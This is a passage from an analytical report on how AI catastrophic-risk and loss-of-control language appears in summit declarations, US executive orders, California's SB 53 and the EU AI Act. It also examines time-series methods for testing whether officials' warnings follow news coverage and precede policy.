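A word that is missing from one text causes trouble, since its odds there are zero and the logarithm of the ratio is infinite. The political scientists Burt Monroe, Michael Colaresi and Kevin Quinn proposed a remedy in 2008. The researcher adds a *prior*, a set of imaginary words in the proportions that are normal for similar documents, to both texts before comparing them:

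log-odds ratio = ln[(a + p) / (A + P − a − p)] − ln[(b + p) / (B + P − b − p)]

Here a and b are the word's counts in the two texts, A and B are the total numbers of words, P is the number of imaginary words, and p is how many of those are the word in question. The standard error is roughly

√[1 / (a + p) + 1 / (b + p)]

and dividing the log-odds ratio by it gives a z-score. By convention, a score beyond about 2 in either direction counts as a real difference.

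"Safety" appears 12 times in the Bletchley text and never in the New Delhi one. The texts are about 1,100 and 900 words long. If similar documents use the word twice per 1,000 words, and the prior is given the weight of 1,000 words, the log-odds ratio is ln(14 / 2,086) − ln(2 / 1,898), or 1.85. The estimated odds of "safety" are therefore about six times as high in the Bletchley text. The standard error is 0.76, which gives a z-score of 2.4.

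| Word | Prior | Bletchley | New Delhi | Log-odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safety | 1,000 words | 12 | 0 | 1.85 | 2.4 |
| safety | 100 words | 12 | 0 | 3.94 | 1.7 |
| security | 1,000 words | 1 | 2 | −0.39 | −0.5 |

The second row shows how unstable the method is in texts this short. The shorter prior has the same proportions, but the estimated difference grows from about sixfold to about fiftyfold and is no longer statistically significant. The New Delhi odds now rest on a fifth of a hypothetical word added by the prior. Neither prior is wrong, so a researcher could get a significant or a non-significant result by choosing between them.

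The result could also have been different if the New Delhi negotiators had copied the two sentences from Paris that commend the earlier summits and mention safety three times. Adding them would have made z about 1.8, even with the longer prior. The formula treats each word as a separate draw, but negotiators add and remove whole sentences, so the standard error understates the true uncertainty.

The third row only partly supports the popular claim that "security" has replaced "safety" in international statements. "Safety" did disappear, but the rise of "security" from one use to two is not evidence of a replacement, since the single use at Bletchley is in "food security".

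### From Order 14110 to Order 14409

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. It defined these models to include ones that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". Loss of control therefore appeared in a legally binding document at almost the same time as in the summit's declaration.

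President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, as Mondaq notes. Linklaters interprets the revocation as a sign of a lighter approach to regulation in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*. A corpus that lists orders by date of signature still includes Order 14110 under 2023, with no end date. A corpus of orders in force is a better measure of policy because it would drop the order on 20 January 2025.

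A replacement order followed three days later, intended to sustain American "global AI dominance" and so promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In December 2025 Trump signed another order, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework. These orders concern the burden of regulation and the competition for leadership much more than any danger from AI.

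Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, returned to the subject of advanced models. It uses "frontier" seven times, including in a heading. It never uses "safety", "catastrophic" or "control", and "risk" appears only in "insider-risk". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* nevertheless has a form of "control" in its title, which is another reason not to count words in summaries.

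The order mostly concerns cybersecurity. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to those models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under the order, this section may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

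Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the access period requested in an earlier draft was 90 days. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. Changing 90 days to 30 in an otherwise identical order would hardly affect a text-similarity score, but it would cut the government's access by two thirds.

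Mondaq calls the June order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything that might slow AI down. A search for catastrophic-risk language would miss that departure.

### Threats and risks in 25 American texts

*Securitization* means successfully presenting an issue as a matter of security, so that exceptional measures seem justified. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined how this happened to AI in 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They distinguish *threat-based* from *risk-based* language. Threat-based language identifies an enemy or a direct danger to survival and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk-based language describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, usually through ordinary regulation.

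The researchers applied 30 codes to the texts and recorded how often each appeared and which appeared together. They found Executive Order 14110 to be mainly risk-based, with "risk" making up 42 percent of its codes, "regulation" 20 percent and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president, "regulation" made up only 3 percent of the codes and "militarization" 11 percent. The report also mentioned China 696 times.

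Some of this difference surely comes from the type of document. An executive order instructs agencies, many of them regulators, and a national security commission writes about armed forces and rivals regardless of what its members think of AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept that institutions shape the language. They also suggest that the party in power may matter, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

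Across the whole collection, the counts support a link between "risk" and "regulation" more clearly than one between "threat" and "militarization". The code "risk" was about three times as common as "threat" (1,135 to 383), but it appeared with "regulation" more than nine times as often (66 to 7). "Militarization" appeared with "risk" 27 times and with "threat" 11 times, close to the ratio expected if it favoured neither. Its connection with "adversary" is clearer, as the two appeared together 18 times, while "regulation" appeared with "adversary" once.

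"Catastrophic" appeared with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times, but never with "militarization". These texts therefore mention catastrophe alongside proposals to govern AI, and hardly ever alongside proposals to use it to win a war. But "control" can refer to arms control or export controls as well as control over a machine, and the collection includes scientists and journalists as well as officials. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that international groups of scientists repeatedly used "catastrophic" in their statements, and saw nothing as urgent in the government documents.

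Their categories don't depend on how bad the predicted outcome is. They class the 2023 extinction statement as threat-based, although it contains the word "risk", because it presents AI as a danger to humanity's survival and compares it with nuclear war. They class the scientists' statements, which warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks", as risk-based because the remedy they propose is research and international governance. A researcher who used the share of threat-based language to measure fear of extinction would miss the scientists' statements.

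The study is a useful guide to what to look for, but it is weak evidence about trends. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the 25 texts themselves and report no test of agreement between coders. They also work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks and argue for the risk-based approach their study describes.

Order 14409 came too late for their collection. Its references to adversaries and "any and all threats to our country" would probably make its language count as threat-based, but its remedy for the most advanced models is a voluntary scheme, which is far from an exceptional measure.

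### "Security" in place of "safety"

One sentence in the 2026 New Delhi text seems to derive from one in the 2023 Bletchley text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was especially urgent. In New Delhi, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" remained important. If the drafters worked from the older sentence, they replaced "risks" with the milder "security aspects" and removed the urgency. The resemblance may also be a coincidence, since diplomats often use such phrases.

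Brookings treats the New Delhi passage on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" as a sign that safety still played a part there. A coder who judged the passage by its meaning might agree, while a count of the word "safety" would suggest that the topic had been dropped. Such a disagreement can be settled by comparing what the old and new wording require people to do. That test doesn't work here because the New Delhi passage contains no requirements.

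Executive orders are more informative. Order 14110 required reports from developers, while Order 14409 offers them a voluntary scheme limited to cyber capabilities, so the policy changed along with the label. The renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute is harder to interpret. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would work on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. The new name marked a narrower remit that still included catastrophic risks, so counting the loss of "safety" as a loss of concern about catastrophe would get the direction of the change wrong.

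A label can also change without a change in policy. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) writes in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies must now use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications.

The federal change of term from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" will badly disrupt any count of these terms in federal documents. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" should fall sharply in late 2026 even if agencies discuss AI as much as before, and mentions of "super intelligence" should rise sharply even if officials are no more alarmed. The bill from Sanders and Casar uses almost the same word, "superintelligence", for the technology it would ban. The space may help distinguish the two senses,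 but only while everyone spells the terms consistently. It is safer to count the old and new federal terms as one and to read each use of "superintelligence" individually.

Companies signed a separate accord at the same time, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A search for "control" or "oversight" near "super intelligence" would flag that description as a warning about losing control of AI, when it is about how companies are managed.

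A program that collects executive orders automatically could misclassify the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) as an order about foster care. The order's web page has a hidden description field, which software often uses to identify a page's subject. After an opening line about the president's authority, this field contains a proclamation for National Adoption Month 2025.

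### Catastrophic risk as a legal term

The summit declarations did not use the word "catastrophic", but California legislators wrote it into law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, then signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, seven weeks before the New Delhi summit. The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

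The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Loss of control therefore counts as a catastrophic risk under SB 53 only if it also involves the required deaths, injuries or damage.

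This threshold is far below human extinction and well below what most people in the debate mean by a catastrophe. An official who cites "catastrophic risk" under SB 53 may mean a cyberattack that costs $2 billion and kills nobody. After January 2026, researchers coding speeches about Californian law need to check whether the speaker is using the legal term or the ordinary one. Statutes also repeat a defined term wherever a duty depends on it, so a high count may reflect only careful drafting.

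The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses the term *systemic risk*. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their possible harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A catastrophe would qualify, but so could widespread damage to fundamental rights that caused no deaths. Adding "systemic risk" to a word list would therefore also match many passages that aren't about catastrophe, including debates about banks, where the term is much older.

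Recital 110 in the act's preamble does refer to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the same words governments had agreed at Bletchley. The shared passage is fourteen words long, so coincidence is very unlikely. A recital explains a law and imposes no duties. However, the EU's code of practice of July 2025, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act, lists loss of control among the systemic risks they must assess.

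The laws and orders also disagree about which models are dangerous enough to matter.

| Instrument | Term | What brings a model within it | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Dual-use foundation model | Could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health; reporting began at 10^26 training operations | Had to report on training and tests |
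| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| SB 53 (2025) | Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Must report serious safety incidents |
| Order 14409 (2026) | Covered frontier model | Classified test of cyber capabilities | May offer the government early access |

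A model could count as "frontier" in California because of the computing power used to train it, but not under Order 14409 because it is bad at hacking. A smaller model that is very good at hacking could count as "frontier" under the order but not in California.

The EU endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention risk, six months after the AI Act's duties on systemic risk began to apply. Its officials had not abandoned the idea of systemic risk, but they already had a binding law on it and little reason to fight over a non-binding text. A declaration can therefore be a poor guide to a government's policy, even when the government signs it willingly.

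The American case is less settled because the federal and state governments disagree. The December 2025 order gives the Justice Department a reason to challenge laws such as SB 53, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. California's definition of catastrophic risk stays in force unless the state legislature, Congress or a court removes it.

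## Time-series tests of whether officials follow the news

Comparing declarations and laws can show that official language changed, but not whether news coverage prompted the change. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether officials' catastrophic-risk language follows the news. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) comes closest, finding that members of Congress posted more about AI on Twitter in weeks when the *New York Times* published more about it. But its data end in 2019, cover AI in general, and don't establish whether the coverage or the posts increased first.

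### Building comparable series

A *time series* is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as the number of AI articles a newspaper publishes each week. Testing who follows whom requires one series for officials and one for the news, and preferably a third for public concern, which could drive both. The series must cover the same weeks and the same subject. If the news series counts every article about AI but the officials' series counts only warnings of catastrophe, a wave of stories about chatbots in schools will look like news that officials ignored.

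A story that breaks on Monday and a senator's reply on Wednesday fall in the same week, so weekly data can't show which came first. Daily data can, but on most days no official mentions an AI catastrophe, and a series of mostly zeros is hard to analyse.

The series should also be *stationary*, meaning that their average level and variability stay roughly constant. Otherwise, any two growing series will correlate, even unrelated ones such as the number of speeches about AI and the price of a stamp. The usual remedy is *differencing*, which replaces each value with the change since the week before. A newspaper that publishes 20, 24 and 23 articles in successive weeks has changes of +4 and −1. The researcher can then test whether an unusually large rise in coverage comes before an unusually large rise in officials' mentions.

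Researchers often run two tests for stationarity because the tests start from opposite assumptions. The augmented Dickey-Fuller test assumes that the series wanders without returning to a fixed level, while the KPSS test assumes that it is stationary. Differencing discards slow movements, so a study of weekly changes could miss officials gradually absorbing two years of alarming coverage.

### Forecasting each series from the other's past

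A *vector autoregression* forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them. With two series and one *lag* (one earlier week), it has two equations:

officials this week = a₁ + b₁ × officials last week + c₁ × news last week + error₁

news this week = a₂ + b₂ × officials last week + c₂ × news last week + error₂

The coefficient c₁ measures how much last week's news helps forecast officials' language, and b₂ measures the reverse. Both can be large at once.

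The Granger test compares two versions of the officials' equation. As *Triggered* (2026), a study of outside influences on extremist groups, describes it, the restricted version uses only the series' own past and the unrestricted version adds the past of the other series. If the addition reduces the forecast errors by more than chance would, news "Granger-causes" officials' language. The test statistic is

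F = [(S₁ − S₂) / q] / [S₂ / (n − k)]

where S₁ and S₂ are the sums of squared errors in the restricted and unrestricted versions, q is the number of news terms added, n is the number of weeks, and k is the number of coefficients in the unrestricted version.

Suppose a researcher has 150 usable weeks and uses two lags of each series, so q is 2 and k is 5. If adding past news cuts the sum of squared errors from 1,000 to 940, F is (60 / 2) / (940 / 145), or about 4.6. The 5 percent threshold is about 3.1, so the result is significant, although past news removed only 6 percent of the squared error.

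To see how large and how lasting an effect is, researchers calculate an *impulse response*, the path that the equations predict after a sudden change in one series. In an invented example, officials' mentions equal 0.3 times last week's mentions plus 0.2 times last week's articles. Articles equal 0.1 times last week's mentions plus 0.5 times last week's articles. All are departures from the normal level. Ten extra articles in week 0 then lead to the following:

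| Week | Extra articles | Extra mentions by officials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The extra mentions eventually total about 6. Ten extra mentions would result in only about 3 extra articles, so in this example news mostly leads.

The zero in week 0 is an assumption. In real weekly data, both series often jump in the same week, and the equations leave this shared jump in their error terms. Before calculating an impulse response, the researcher usually has to decide which series moved first within the week. The calculation then attributes the shared jump to that series. If most reactions take less than a week, this decision can determine the result.

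### Congress, the *New York Times* and the public

Schiff built weekly series for January 2017 to December 2019 from 4.9 million public posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mention "artificial intelligence". He used word lists to identify which posts and articles discussed AI in terms of ethics, innovation or international competition.

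His main analysis measures how each pair of series moved together within the same week, allowing for trends and for errors that carry over from one week to the next. The table shows how much one series rose above its weekly average when the other rose by one *standard deviation*, a typical fluctuation. The figure in brackets is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no link.

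| Link | All AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Times* to Congress | 13.1% (0.024) | 13.6% (0.079) | 18.0% (0.012) | 3.7% (0.736) |
| Congress to *Times* | 8.5% (0.010) | 6.1% (0.119) | 9.0% (0.003) | 1.2% (0.740) |
| Public to Congress | 22.4% (0.003) | 13.1% (0.149) | 20.2% (0.015) | 3.7% (0.733) |
| Congress to public | 2.4% (0.002) | 2.8% (0.161) | 1.7% (0.042) | 1.4% (0.694) |

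More coverage in the *Times* was associated with more posts from Congress, and the public's link to Congress was stronger. No link for the ethics or competition frame was significant at the 5 percent level, nor was any link between the *Times* and the public.

A simple same-week regression gives the same p-value whichever series the researcher treats as the cause. Schiff's models are a little more elaborate, but his p-values still come in similar pairs, such as 0.003 and 0.002 for the public and Congress. The 13.1 and 8.5 percent therefore do not show that the *Times* influenced Congress more than Congress influenced the *Times*.

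The percentages differ mainly because some series fluctuate more than others relative to their average. Congress posted about AI only a few times a week, so a typical fluctuation was a large share of its weekly total. The public posted more than 30,000 times a week, and its total was proportionally much steadier. The contrast between 22.4 and 2.4 percent would look much the same whether influence ran mostly from the public to Congress, as Schiff infers from it, or mostly from Congress to the public.

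The percentages are also calculated from weekly averages that don't match the paper's totals. Over about 156 weeks, 1,477 congressional posts come to 9.5 a week, but the paper's average is 6.66. For the *Times*, 5,773 articles come to 37 a week, but the paper's average is 18.56. Perhaps the totals include duplicates that Schiff later removed. If the higher averages were used, the 13.1 percent would fall to about 9 and the 8.5 percent to about 4.

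Schiff also ran a vector autoregression with all three groups and two weekly lags, which is better suited to testing whose attention changed first. Congress responded to a jump in public posts, but the public did not respond to Congress. Congress's response to the *Times* was smaller, and its confidence interval included zero. Public posts accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, and the *Times* for 4 to 5 percent. The other groups accounted for only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in the attention of the public and the *Times*. When he repeated the analysis by frame, the public's influence on Congress appeared for innovation but not for ethics or competition.

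These results suggest that the public moved before Congress, and that the news may have too, but they are fragile. When Schiff related pairs of series using only lags of one, two or three weeks, the effects were not significant. His other checks also favoured a same-week link. His kind of impulse response analysis requires an assumption about who moved first within the week, and he doesn't report the order he chose. Some of the influence he attributes to the public could therefore be same-week movement.

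A few members may account for much of the congressional series. Only 291 members posted about AI in three years. Schiff estimated that a typical rise in the public's posts about AI was associated with 5.45 extra posts a week from the 42 members most engaged with AI, but only 1.10 from Congress as a whole. Both estimates can be right only if the other members posted less about AI when the public posted more, which seems unlikely.

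Catastrophic risk was not one of the frames. Schiff notes that an "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, became prominent only in the 2020s. His list of ethics terms includes "human control", "threat" and "fear", so it would have picked up some warnings of catastrophe but grouped them with posts about privacy and racist software. The absence of a significant link for ethics is therefore very weak evidence about catastrophic-risk language.

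The frames are even less informative for the *Times*, because a long article is likely to contain at least one word from any broad list. The innovation list, which includes "growth" and "change", matched 90 percent of the articles, and the ethics list matched 68 percent, so these series are little more than counts of all AI articles.

Schiff acknowledges that his models leave out events that could have influenced all three groups, but he thinks it plausible that officials and the public learned about AI mostly from the media and from each other. That assumption was fair for 2017 to 2019 but is much harder to accept after the release of ChatGPT, when members of Congress could try a chatbot themselves and company executives came to warn them in person.

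### Daily data from other subjects

Daily data can separate reactions that occur within the same week. In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) used daily data to compare about 650,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014 with tweets from 36 large media outlets and several samples of the public. A topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, identified 46 political issues, including gun violence and the minimum wage but not AI.

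Their vector autoregression used seven daily lags and pooled 46 issues, with two years of daily data for each. If Democratic supporters devote an extra 10 percentage points of their tweets to an issue for one day, the model predicts that Democrats in Congress will devote about 3 extra points to it in total over the next 15 days. Republicans in Congress respond similarly to their own supporters. A jump of the same size among the general public leads to 2 extra points from Democrats in Congress and 1.5 from Republicans, though the general public's attention to a political issue rarely jumps by that much.

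Barberá and colleagues also found that shifts in media attention predicted later shifts in the attention of members of Congress better than the reverse. This is the best evidence that members of Congress tend to follow the news, though the researchers say they can't rule out unobserved causes of both. The result is also an average across issues, and the effects varied when they analysed each issue separately, so AI could be an exception.

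Schiff found that the public leads Congress, but his "public" consisted of people who used an AI hashtag. They probably have more in common with the attentive citizens in the earlier study, who follow major news outlets and had somewhat more influence than the general public. His finding therefore may not conflict with the weak effect of the general public here.

British data show that whether politicians follow the news can depend on the subject. *Who is driving the conversation?* (2024) reports Granger tests on the daily Twitter activity of MPs and journalists. Journalists clearly led on COVID. On Ukraine, the cost of living and Brexit, each group's activity helped to forecast the other's. For Ukraine, journalists' activity predicted that of MPs at every lag from one to seven days, while MPs' activity predicted that of journalists only at six and seven days. The MPs' lead of about a week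 could reflect the parliamentary timetable more than any influence on journalists.

### From news coverage to laws

Sheshadri, Hang and Singh (2018), in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation*, tested whether news coverage comes before new federal laws. They collected nearly 100,000 articles on about fifty subjects from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. They then looked for *prenatal periods*, when a subject receives a lot of coverage and the articles resemble one another, usually because one story dominates. The number of articles about surveillance more than tripled in 2013, for example, and 93 percent were mainly about Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret files on government spying.

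About 42 percent of the laws followed a prenatal period, but this figure means little unless we know how common those periods were. If they covered four years in ten, about 40 percent of laws would follow one by chance. The Granger tests are more informative, with a median F of 5.63 against a threshold of 4.45. A median above the threshold guarantees only that about half the subjects passed. The threshold also suggests that a typical test used one lag and only about 20 yearly values.

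Yearly data are too coarse to show whether officials follow the news. Sheshadri and colleagues' main example is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. Coverage of children's privacy doubled between 1995 and 1999, which they treat as a precursor of the law. But they also report that Congress first considered the bill in April 1998, so some of the coverage may have been about the bill. Despite its title, their paper shows at most that news often comes first. A yearly test of officials' statements on AI catastrophe since 2022 would have five data points.

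### Who warns of AI risk in Swedish newspapers

Officials can follow the news only if other people put warnings about AI in it first. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined who did so in Sweden. They searched newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. The rest came from companies, non-governmental organisations, and teams of academics and company staff.

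Three researchers divided the articles among themselves and classified each by the kind of risk central to its argument. Eleven concerned long-term risk, which covers hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence. Academics wrote eight of these, and company staff wrote the other three, two of them with academics. Politicians wrote none. One mathematician wrote four of the academics' eight articles.

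The study concludes that an academic elite is steering the debate. Its data show who wrote the articles, but it doesn't measure whether politicians changed what they said in response, which steering would require. The absence of politicians from the long-term category is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the table of risks by author accounts for only 12 of their 14 articles. Even if politicians were as likely as anyone else to write about long-term risk, chance would leave them with no such articles about one time in ten.

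Opinion pages are also an imperfect measure of politicians' views, because editors choose what to print and a member of the Swedish parliament who fears AI can say so in a debate or a motion instead. Still, the study makes it plausible that the warnings reached Swedish newspapers without much help from politicians. Its data end just before the Bletchley summit, when more politicians had a reason to take up the subject.

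### How coverage of AI risk has moved

Researchers agree that AI coverage grew enormously after ChatGPT, but they agree less about whether it became more alarmed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more cautious and even alarmist. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive coverage that emphasised economics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that research on American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023 found more tension and uncertainty than simple hype.

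Some of the disagreement probably comes from dates, since many of the reviewed studies must have used coverage from before ChatGPT. Some comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to infer the moral of 12,924 news stories published since 2022, and found that North American stories were more cautionary than those from China, India and the Middle East. A cautionary story can be about cheating in exams, so this measures negativity more than catastrophic risk.

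A University of Nottingham blog post reported that a search of the Nexis news archive found more than 2,000 English-language items on AI and existential risk between 2005 and 2023, about 200 of them in British newspapers. Interest rose noticeably from around 2017, well before ChatGPT. The count isn't adjusted for the growth of AI coverage in general, so it can't show whether existential risk took up a larger share of that coverage.

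Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used GPT-4o to summarise and classify the harms in AI articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risk, which in their scheme includes loss of control, appeared in 7.24 percent of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm. That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of all the AI articles whose text they obtained. The share was 9.1 percent in right-leaning outlets and 6.8 percent in left-leaning ones.

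These figures are averages for the whole period, so they don't show whether the share rose or fell. Splitting the articles by date would leave only about 35 a month across all 27 countries, too few for a weekly series in any one country.

Allaham and colleagues could obtain the text of only 26 percent of the articles on their final list, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. In a related study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they obtained 17.5 percent. This gap matters because officials and their staff surely read newspapers that charge for access. If more newspapers adopted paywalls during the period, the mix of outlets in the sample would also change, which could look like a change in coverage.

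News articles need the same careful coding as speeches. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) discusses apocalyptic warnings to criticise them. A researcher could reasonably count the article as attention to the subject, but not as a warning.

The news may also quote the officials themselves. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* found that, after ChatGPT's release, more mentions of AI came in sentences with quotations and comments. If the people quoted included ministers or senators, their warnings would appear in both the news series and the officials' series, and the two would move together even if officials ignored the press.

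### A feasible test for 2022 to 2026

A better test would start with a coded series of officials' warnings, with the coding corrected using a sample read by hand. The news series should come from an archive that includes paywalled newspapers and should leave out stories that mainly report what officials said. The public series could use weekly data on internet searches.

Monthly data would be easier to collect, but the years 2022 to 2026 contain only 60 months, which is too few. With four lags each of the series for officials, news and the public, every equation has 12 lagged terms and a constant, or 13 coefficients. The first four months lack a complete set of lags, so only 56 months are available to estimate them. Adding model releases, with a term for the current month and each of the previous four, raises the number of coefficients to 18.

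| Data for 2022–2026 | Usable periods | Coefficients per equation | Periods left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 56 | 13 | 43 |
| Monthly, with model releases | 56 | 18 | 38 |
| Weekly | 256 | 13 | 243 |
| Weekly, with model releases | 256 | 18 | 238 |

Suppose that past coverage explains 5 percent of the variation in officials' language that the other terms leave unexplained, which is close to Schiff's figure for the *Times*. A monthly test with 13 coefficients would then detect the link only about one time in five, so failing to find it would be almost no evidence against it. A weekly test would detect it more than four times in five, but this overstates the advantage of weekly data, because weekly counts of rare language are noisier, which may make the link harder to detect.

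The monthly test could also find links that aren't there. Three series have six possible directions of influence. If there were no real links and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would still be about 26 percent. The researcher should therefore state in advance which link matters most.

Even the 60 months are not all useful, because officials probably used very little catastrophic-risk language before the spring of 2023. *Point process analysis of geographical diffusion of news in Argentina* (2024) found that Granger tests performed badly on news coverage, perhaps partly because some topics received no attention until a particular event. One was a diplomatic conflict that began when a plane landed in Argentina in June 2022, so anything the method detected on that topic before then was noise. If the AI series started in May 2023,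 44 months would remain, and subtracting the lags and 13 coefficients would leave only 27 degrees of freedom.

A model release can prompt both news coverage and officials' warnings, making the coverage look like the cause of the warnings. Suppose a company releases a powerful model and reporters write 30 extra articles that week. Legislators give their warnings a week later, at the next sitting. If the equations had no term for the release, the articles would appear to have prompted the warnings, even if every legislator had learned about the model directly from the company. Including the release and its lags lets the researcher test whether coverage helps to forecast officials' language beyond what the release would predict. If companies release models nearly every week, a yes-or-no variable won't help much, and the researcher would need to set a rule in advance for which releases count.

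Researchers can work around the small number of weekly observations by choosing warnings whose timing neither officials nor reporters controlled and comparing daily language before and after each one. Candidates include the 2023 extinction statement and the warnings of September 2026, which became the top story on US evening news (Bonilla, 2026, *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*). This comparison shows who reacted first, but officials and reporters may both be reacting to the warning. To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers would need similar warnings that received different amounts of it for unrelated reasons, for example because a hurricane dominated the news on the day one came out. If officials said less after that warning, coverage probably affected what they said.

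There may be too few such pairs in one country. Barberá and colleagues gained statistical power by pooling issues, and a study of catastrophic risk could do so by pooling countries. Chueri and Törnberg's speeches from 33 parliaments cover 40 months, which would give 1,320 monthly observations once someone coded the speeches for catastrophic risk. The statistical model could include a separate constant for each month to absorb anything that affected every country equally, such as OpenAI releasing a new AI model. It would then compare parliaments in countries where newspapers covered the danger heavily with those in countries where they did not. Coverage seems to vary enough for this, since Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 9 percent of European articles on AI harms and much less often in African ones.

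An experiment would give the clearest answer. Sheshadri and colleagues describe earlier work in which King and colleagues arranged for small news outlets to publish on chosen subjects and found that public involvement in those subjects rose briefly. For AI, researchers could arrange stories about loss of control in randomly chosen weeks and check whether legislators from the outlets' home areas raised the subject more often.

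## Testing whether the language precedes policy action

Even if officials take their warnings from the news, those warnings might still help to predict what governments do next. Whether they do depends heavily on what counts as policy action. Fifteen days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the dangers of AI in September 2026, two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. That was a quick response if bills count as action, but no law had followed by December.

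### From a bill to a lasting law

Policy outcomes can be ranked by how far a measure gets. The lowest outcome is the introduction of a bill, which takes a legislator little effort and needs nobody else's agreement. Passage by one chamber, passage by both and signature into law each take more support. Entry into force, when people have to obey the law, ranks above these, and survival after a change of government ranks highest. An executive order skips the legislative stages because the president signs it alone, but the next president can revoke it just as easily.

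Few AI bills in Congress get past introduction. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists 64 bills in its sections on consumer protection and on restrictions for companies that develop or use AI. As of 3 August 2026, 61 had got no further than introduction, two had passed one chamber, and one had become law. The firm chose which bills to include, so these figures don't give exact rates for all AI legislation.

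Perhaps five of the 64 bills concern large-scale dangers. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The other three cover incident reporting, agreements between companies to delay risky models, and Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on data centres. None of the five had passed a chamber, but this is weak evidence that such bills do worse than others. If the three bills that did pass a chamber had been picked at random from the 64, there would be about a 78 percent chance that none of these five was among them.

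Some of these bills were also very new. The kill switch bill had only just appeared when Ahmed mentioned it on 30 July, so recording it as a failure in August would be a mistake. Statisticians call such a case *censored* because the observation ends before the outcome has had time to occur.

By December 2026, six measures on advanced AI had reached very different rungs.

| Measure | Adopted | In force | Survived a change of government |
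|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 (US, 2023) | Yes | No longer | No |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | No, vetoed | No | – |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Not yet tested |
| Order 14409 (US, 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not yet tested |
| Sanders and Casar's superintelligence ban (US, 2026) | No | No | – |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, 2026) | No | No | – |

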